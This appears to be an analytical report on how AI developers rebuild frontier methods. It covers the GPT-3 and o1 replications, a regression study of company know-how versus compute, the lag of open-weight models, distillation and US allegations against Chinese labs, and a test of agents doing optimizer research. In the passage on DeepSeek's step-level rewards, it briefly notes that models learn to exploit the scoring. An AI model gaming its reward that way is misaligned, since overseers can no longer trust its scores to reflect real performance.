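Developers can catch up faster just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once somebody had broken it. In 2020, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they didn't know how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with scale. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI's charts for o1 may have had a similar effect, because they showed that more reinforcement learning kept improving the results.

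Competitors have often begun similar work before a new model is made public. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, before GPT-3 was public. He said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not establish how much of the speedup came from inside knowledge, the published paper or the publicity that followed.

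DeepSeek had a similar head start. It had published GRPO months before o1 appeared, and Epoch AI finds that it developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024. It finished the work in four months, but a developer starting from nothing would have needed longer. Alibaba also released a weaker reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024.

Hints in papers and talks help less reliably. AlphaFold 2's outline pointed the academics in the right direction. After o1's launch, CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step examples written by people. R1-Zero achieved most of o1's performance without such examples. DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, an idea that OpenAI researchers had helped to develop publicly, but gave up because steps are hard to define and judge, and models learn to exploit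 the scoring. In October 2024, three contributors to o1 gave a public talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, about how reinforcement learning taught the model to break problems into steps and correct its errors. That describes the result of the training better than the method.

Public tools make each later attempt easier. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program for training large language models across many chips, supplied a significant part of the code for OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which other developers gradually publish substitutes for the pieces the first lab withheld.

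### Failures, costs and head starts

These three cases probably make rebuilding look easier than it is, because a company that spent six months failing to rebuild o1, for example, would have little reason to announce it. One of the two open attempts to copy GPT-3 fell short, and people know about it because EleutherAI worked in public.

Counting from the announcement also understates the leader's head start. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. If so, DeepMind was 14 months behind with Gopher rather than seven. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it in September 2024.

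Developers who rebuild a method still have to pay for experiments. Cottier estimates that Meta spent $6 million on computing for OPT-175B, including trial and error, of which $1.7 million went to the final training run. For GPT-3, he estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million, including $12 million on the final run. Much of Meta's saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. The final run took about 28 percent of Meta's total and 24 percent of OpenAI's, so knowing OpenAI's settings doesn't seem to have spared Meta most of the experimenting, although both estimates are very uncertain. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure also excludes experiments, as well as roughly $5.3 million for pre-training the base model.

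Richer labs can copy the rebuilt version in turn. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun said that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning research on language models. Economists have measured how much companies in general benefit from other firms' research. In one paper, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10 percent. Epoch AI cites this result as a sign that such benefits are modest.

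It is also disputed how independently DeepSeek worked, since OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected it of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use such outputs in pre-training, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The Qwen2-Math-7B result supports the claim that the method works without copied reasoning, because that model came out before o1 and could not have learned from o1's reasoning. However, the result was 22.3 percent on AIME, far below R1's 79.8 percent.

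More recent cases are harder to judge. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models soon matched the scores of the first reliable agents, but matching scores doesn't show that anyone rebuilt the method behind them. All three of the better-documented cases also began with a public announcement, from which competitors learned what to aim for. If a lab finds a better way to filter training text and never mentions it, competitors may not know there is anything to rebuild.

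## How much know-how stays with individual developers

An unannounced method should still show up in results, because a company that has one can train better models with the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this effect in 809 language models. They conclude that some companies use compute far more efficiently than others, but that the best models lead mainly because they were trained with more compute. The efficiency differences are probably real, though much of what the team measured isn't secret. The conclusion about the best models is less reliable, because it depends on compute figures that are uncertain for closed models and look wrong for at least one important open model.

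### Separating know-how from compute

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the data come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which tested open-weight models the same way, and data on closed models come from other sources. The team measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing scores zero. It calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

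Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so extra compute raises a score of 95 percent by fewer points than a score of 50 percent. To allow for this, the team converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which are zero at 50 percent and negative below it. It then fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

- cᵢ is the training compute of model i, and β is the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. β₀ is a constant.

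- δₜ is shared progress, the average improvement at equal compute since the first period. The study has three periods, which begin in October 2022, October 2023 and July 2024.

- νⱼ is the company effect. It shows how much better company j's models score than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Ten companies have an effect of their own.

- εᵢ is whatever remains for the individual model, such as its fine-tuning, its specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

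The fitted β is 0.79, and shared progress by the last period is 0.69. A developer in the last period therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to reach a given score than a similar developer in the first.

The same gain can instead raise the score. A score of 30 percent has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.69 gives −0.16, or about 46 percent. Ten times the compute would have raised the score from 30 percent to about 49 percent.

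### Differences between companies and within them

Applying the same conversion to the published company effects gives the following factors:

| Developer | Added log-odds | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3× | No |
| Meta | 0.54 | 4.8× | Borderline |
| Google | 0.63 | 6.2× | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7.0× | Yes |
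| Anthropic | 0.74 | 8.7× | No |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10× | No |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13× | No |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5× | Yes |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61× | Yes |

The study's estimates are least informative for the companies whose secrets matter most here. It estimates that OpenAI is 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but the rough 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 550, even if β is exactly right. OpenAI could therefore be anywhere from several times less efficient to hundreds of times as efficient.

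Models from the same company also differ widely. Among the ten companies' models, one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for the company and the release period. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the spread was 186-fold. Some of this must come from specialised models and bad data. But if even half of it is real, a company's know-how doesn't reliably produce efficient models.

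Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores and model-specific factors explain 47 percent. Company effects explain between 14 and 34 percent, depending on which models the analysis includes, and shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent.

### Why know-how seems to matter least at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues tracked the best score over time, which rose from 30.2 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also tracked which model reached 15 percent with the least compute. Among the major developers, this was at first Google's Flan-UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

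| Contribution to log-odds | Best model | Least compute for 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | about 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Effect of that change | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The entries are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

The team calculates that compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. It bases its headline claim, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, on these figures. In the other comparison, shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally. When the team included small developers, the compute needed to reach 15 percent fell about 8,000-fold.

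This contrast comes mostly from the choice of comparison. Shared progress adds 0.7 in both columns. A 7.5-fold gain helps OpenAI as much as anyone else, and it looks small only beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute. In the other comparison, compute fell while the score stayed about the same, so know-how had to account for the whole improvement.

There may also be a real difference, because small models are cheaper to experiment on and a developer can train one with help from a larger model. The team found that companies with smaller models tended to be more efficient, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

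An outside developer trying to match an older ability needs good methods more than a large budget. Nvidia's company effect is about ten times Google's, so a developer with Google's efficiency would need roughly ten times as much compute as Nvidia to reach the same modest score. Matching the newest models takes a great deal of compute, however good the developer's methods are. Even a 60-fold efficiency advantage like Microsoft's would offset only a small part of a 5,000-fold compute shortfall.

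Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. That seems right when a developer has far less compute than its rivals. But while compute grew 5,000-fold between 2023 and 2025, the leading labs have only about ten times as much as their closest Chinese rivals, and several of the measured company effects are about that large. Know-how could therefore determine which of two large developers is ahead, even though compute explains most of the progress both have made.

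### Doubtful compute figures

The study puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which is what the formula gives when all 671 billion parameters are counted. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so only the parameters used for each token should count. That gives the figure of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ mentioned earlier, some 18 times lower. Such an error would make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, which may be why it comes last in the table of companies.

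The error also weakens one of the study's main checks. The team used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 closed models and describes those estimates as very uncertain. When it repeated the analysis without them, it again found that compute was the main driver at the frontier. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2 percent.

With the corrected figure, DeepSeek-V3 took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a fourfold increase would add about 0.5. The actual rise was 1.8, so compute would explain roughly a quarter of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β and the company effects. Still, it suggests the opposite of the published result.

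The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 could also be too high. In the study, GPT-4.5's model-specific factors contributed 1.3 less in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's, equivalent to a 44-fold reduction in compute. If GPT-4.5's real compute was a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of the apparent inefficiency would disappear.

GPT-4.5 may also have been an inefficient model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, with less compute because it focused on post-training a smaller model. The frontier therefore advanced at least once without a larger training run, soon after the period the study covers.

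The results also change when the team splits the major developers' 122 models into a smaller and a larger half by training compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half. Shared progress is equivalent to about a 1.7-fold increase in compute for the smaller models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress, and about a 50-fold increase for the larger ones.

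The 50-fold figure is not very reliable. It rests on only 61 models, and random errors in the compute figures make compute look less useful than it is, which inflates any gain expressed in compute. Still, the split gives no evidence that know-how matters less for large models. Nvidia ranks first among the ten companies overall but last in the larger half, which is hard to reconcile with a single store of know-how that makes all of its models efficient.

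### What goes into a company effect

Mertens and colleagues define a company's "secret sauce" broadly, to include good datasets, fine-tuning methods, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers. The two companies with the largest effects both relied on teacher models, and the study seems to leave out the compute used to train them.

Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it already had and training the smaller network to imitate the original, according to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024). The smaller network has 4.19 billion parameters and trained on 90 billion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which matches the study's figure for the whole model, so that figure leaves out the compute used to train the original. Nvidia trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which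 took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. With that included, Minitron took about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, and the 50-fold fall in compute disappears.

Whether to include the cost of training the large model depends on the question. Nvidia could reuse its large model to make several smaller ones, so the extra cost of each was low. An outsider with access to a suitable open-weight model could do the same, but one starting from nothing would have to train a large model first.

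Microsoft's advantage probably comes in part from its Phi models. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) state that earlier Phi models largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4. But Phi-4 beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, with hardly any change to the previous architecture. They attribute the improvement to better data, much of it synthetic, along with the order of training and new post-training methods.

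Training data can give a company an advantage without any secret technique. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which label and produce training data, each take in around $1 billion a year, apparently mostly from large AI labs. A rival with enough money could buy similar data, but a university group couldn't afford it, even if it knew exactly what the labs had ordered.

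Some companies may also prepare their models better for the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on a well-known mathematics benchmark with their scores on similar, newly written questions. Microsoft's phi-2 solved 56.9 percent of the old questions and 49.5 percent of the new ones, and the Phi family showed signs of overfitting. But the score of Google's Gemma 7B dropped by about as much as phi-2's, so test preparation can't explain much of Microsoft's lead over Google.

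In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) give stronger evidence that preparation matters. They tested 56 models before any fine-tuning. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on grade-school mathematics. When they fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, both gaps shrank to half a point.

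Differences between developers shrank in the same way. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the compute used to train them. The practice set for MMLU had only about 30 million tokens, so an outsider could remove this kind of disadvantage with very little training.

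On MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that Mertens and colleagues used, practice removed less of the gap, reducing the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. The test questions had ten possible answers, but most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions to four answers as well, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6. Practice therefore explains between a third and two thirds of the lead on this benchmark.

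Part of the 7.5-fold shared gain may also be practice at multiple-choice questions. The whole gain appears between the study's first period, which ends in September 2023, and its second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers began to mention test-like training material in their reports at about that time. Among the ten major companies alone, the gain was about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant.

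### Companies choose how much compute to use

A regression like this one can also go wrong because companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) simulates data in which efficiency grows 45 percent a year. The usual method gives an estimate of 16.5 percent if developers with better methods tend to use more data, and 93 percent if they tend to use less. The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumptions.

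Company effects remove part of this problem, because they account for lasting differences between developers. They don't help when a company tries several recipes on small models and saves its largest run for the best one. The regression would then attribute some of the effect of know-how to compute. Companies also do the opposite and use enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 widely recognised cases of this. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly vary compute or algorithms, but nobody outside the labs can afford to run them at the frontier.

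### How much of the advantage is secret

Nvidia published the method behind Minitron, and Microsoft described its general approach to Phi, so the two largest company effects in the study come at least partly from methods that outsiders could read about. Other developers may still have scored worse because they lacked the teacher models, the data or the staff, or because they had no interest in small models. Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume. Their results are consistent with that but don't show it, because each company has a single effect for the whole two and a half years. A lead that rivals closed within six months could look the same as one that lasted throughout.

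On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 of the models descend from just 211 base models, and the team gave each one the token count of its base model. Many of the small developers' entries in the comparison group are probably fine-tuned versions of models from Meta, Alibaba or other large companies. If so, these developers already benefit from much of the large companies' know-how, and the company effects understate how far behind small developers would be without open weights.

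Data on research spending are also inconclusive. A company that can copy the leaders would probably devote a larger share of its compute to final training runs than they do. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax devotes a larger share than OpenAI, but Zhipu AI doesn't.

### Faster estimates and reasoning models

The 7.5-fold shared gain is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods. This is close to the nearly threefold rate Ho and colleagues found, and far below the 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. But the 50-fold fall from Flan-UL2 to Minitron took roughly a year and a half, or about 14-fold a year. Both of the faster estimates are based on whichever model needs the least compute for a given score, and both include models that learned from larger ones. The shared gain is an average over all developers. Very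 fast estimates may therefore describe what the most efficient developer can do at a given moment, while a typical outsider improves several times more slowly.

Reasoning models are the largest gap in the study. The team excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because their training compute doesn't reflect the extra computation they do when answering. When the team included them, compute explained less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that reasoning methods improved performance on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer had.

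Repeating the study for 2026 would be hard, because the leading labs no longer report their training compute.

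## What outsiders gain from using frontier models

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly three to six months on public benchmarks. The gap is probably this small in part because their developers train them on the closed models' answers. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute they need several-fold, which is not enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute. Developers also use frontier models to write code and run experiments, but it is much less clear how much this speeds up their research. If frontier labs stopped releasing their strongest models, outsiders would lose part of both benefits.

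### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI bases its four-month average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day.

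The test is lenient. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the strict test. However, K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may pass the lenient test against models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

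The lag hasn't been shrinking on this index. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months since January 2023.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method, finding for each open-weight model the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

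Raschka also counted the lag on the day each model's weights became public:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

After an open model is released, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI averages over this cycle, while Raschka's December figures describe one point in it, so the two counts agree about as well as can be expected.

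The release-day lags don't fall steadily either. Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halve with each era, but they measured a different lag, the time open developers took to match the first closed model of a new kind.

Both counts probably understate the real gap because they compare only released models. For instance, Epoch AI's data include Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which is unreleased and has no score on the index. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones.

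A developer can trail the frontier by only a few months while using far less training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much. Moonshot, which developed K2.5, could have made up the difference with its own inventions, published methods, or the outputs of closed models. US agencies allege that it trained on outputs from GPT-5 and other models.

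### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 70 percent and "Lyon" 20 percent, the student learns to match both numbers. This requires the teacher's weights or an API that returns probabilities. Customers of closed models usually see only the finished text, so they train on that instead. Most people now mean this second method when they say "distillation", though Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate.

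The second method has four steps:

1. The developer takes a model that has already been through pre-training, either its own or someone else's open-weight model.

2. It gives the teacher a large set of questions or tasks and records the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher displays it.

3. It throws out bad answers, such as mathematics solutions that end in the wrong number.

4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

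If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the fourth step adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher actually wrote. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, applied to much better text.

Distillation needs very little compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on that many tokens once takes about 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, nearly 5,000 times as much. So distillation adds little to the compute used to train the base model, but someone still has to train that model.

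### What the student picks up

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares them on AIME, on an easier set of competition problems called MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
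| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The benefit depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student loses less than 5 points on MATH but more than 20 on each of the other two. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the smallest student scores only 9 points above guessing. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It cites this difference as a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

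A likely explanation is that a small model can learn to work through problems from a modest number of examples, but must already have learned the facts of chemistry or biology. OpenAI's "mini" models fit this explanation, since they often do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

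The evidence for broad ability is more limited. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. At a fixed model size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 needed roughly a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of how Ai2 built the model, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving.

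The other comparison uses OpenAI's mini models, which OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. The mini models may have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head tests, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 mini is 4.4 points behind GPT-5, about half the average gap between open and closed models. OpenAI has full access to its larger models, so an outsider training only on their text output would probably do somewhat worse.

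Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving mostly on these two cases. Neither isolates the effect of distillation, and both leave out the compute used to train the teacher, as does the figure for Nvidia's Minitron.

### Why developers still need reinforcement learning

Distillation works best when the student model has to answer the kind of question the teacher has answered many times. It works less well for long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, that require the model to take many actions and react to the results. Epoch AI reports Lambert's argument that reasoning across a wide range of such settings typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

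One reason is that the student makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't make. An early error puts it in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, which makes further errors more likely. Even without that effect, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes only about 37 percent of tasks that take 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reinforcement learning trains the model on the situations it actually gets into and teaches it how to recover from them. A student that only imitates will also rarely become better than its teacher.

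Developers therefore still have to build the training environments, which are simulated computers, code repositories and websites with automatic checks of whether the model succeeded. They also have to pay for the model's many attempts. A frontier model's outputs can make this cheaper. As the example of DeepSeek's algorithm showed, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If examples from a stronger model raise its success rate from zero to a few attempts in sixteen, reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

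This makes it hard to say how much distillation contributed to a finished model. A small amount of distilled data early on might save a lot of computation later, or the developer might have reached the same result a few weeks later with its own examples.

### The allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic complained about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. In a letter to members of a US House committee on China, OpenAI reported evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026).

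The US government went further on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

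Their specific claims include the following:

- DeepSeek used American models' outputs to train R1 and V3. The agencies call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

- Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other abilities.

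- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for the reasoning and programming abilities of its M2 model.

- StepFun used a range of Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model.

The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it, a much stronger claim than Toner's or Epoch AI's. They say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary doesn't quantify either saving. Their main argument for the "core" claim is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is better evidence of how much the companies wanted the data than of how much the data helped them.

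The volume seems large enough to matter. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what it takes to distil R1, and Lambert judged that this much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges for all three companies together, so if MiniMax got 100 billion tokens, its exchanges must have averaged over 6,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long programming tasks. Still, 100 billion tokens is under 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

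The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But according to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the alleged distillation. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before at least eight of the twelve existed. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. In that case, the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made it famous. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, whose performance R1 matched.

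The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights for anyone to use, so a model's presence on the list doesn't show that Moonshot accessed it improperly.

### The replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the September accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry also called them groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

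The same ministry had made a more specific argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. A spokesperson said the interval between American and Chinese releases was too short for distillation to explain the Chinese models' abilities (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Anthropic's Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness record (quoted in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item).

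Fifteen days is too short to train a model like K3 from scratch, but it may be long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one, because distillation takes so little compute. DeepSeek's two main reinforcement learning runs for its reasoning models took less than 12 days in total. Raschka's figures also imply that Fable 5 first became public around 9 June, about five weeks before K3, although customers may not have been able to use it throughout that time. The timing therefore makes it less likely that Moonshot built K3 mainly out of Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them to finish it.

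Independent researchers also objected to the accusation in July, before the agencies published their longer account. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several cited the lack of evidence, while others cited K3's own technical innovations. Moonshot may well have both invented new methods and trained on a rival's outputs, since one doesn't rule out the other.

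The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, but let foreign companies release products that perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. Digital Policy Alert summarises the memorandum in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

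K3 fits the memorandum's description fairly well. It beat Fable 5 in the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, yet they kept using Fable for their daily work. On the index that Raschka uses, K3 only matched a closed model older than Fable 5. Officials who claim both that distillation is the core of these companies' work and that it produces inferior copies should expect the lag to persist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew that conclusion in September, saying that China distils American models and "can never get ahead".

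### AI agents as research labour

A developer can also benefit from a frontier model by using it for work, without training on its outputs. The US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and improve its internal software. Thousands of other companies use such agents in the same way, and the labs encourage this.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, ran the best public test of agents as researchers, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For about two weeks, it let two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, work on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps. They ran about 10,000 experiments, using 14,000 hours of time on otherwise idle chips. At $3 an hour, that time would cost about $42,000.

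| Session | Claude Code, steps | Codex, steps |
|---|---|---|
| First, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| Second, after seeing each other's work | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Claude Code beat the final human record of 2,990 steps by 60 steps, or 2 percent. About 20 of those steps came from removing harmful components.

The agents were good at trying many settings and combining methods, but nearly all of the methods came from people. The agents could read the contest's public records and the code that contributors had proposed. The winning entry relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had posted. Claude Code found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent, which then looked at the latest proposals. In a separate session where Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents produced plenty of ideas, but none improved on the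 baseline.

They also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would avoid. When testing a new optimizer, they didn't always adjust the learning rate first, so they may have dropped promising methods too early. Codex sometimes stopped a run before the learning rate had finished falling, though some methods show their advantage in that final stage. Claude Code kept declaring itself finished and waiting for instructions, which lost about 22 hours in the first session. People intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Prime Intellect regards its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because it set up the experiment quickly.

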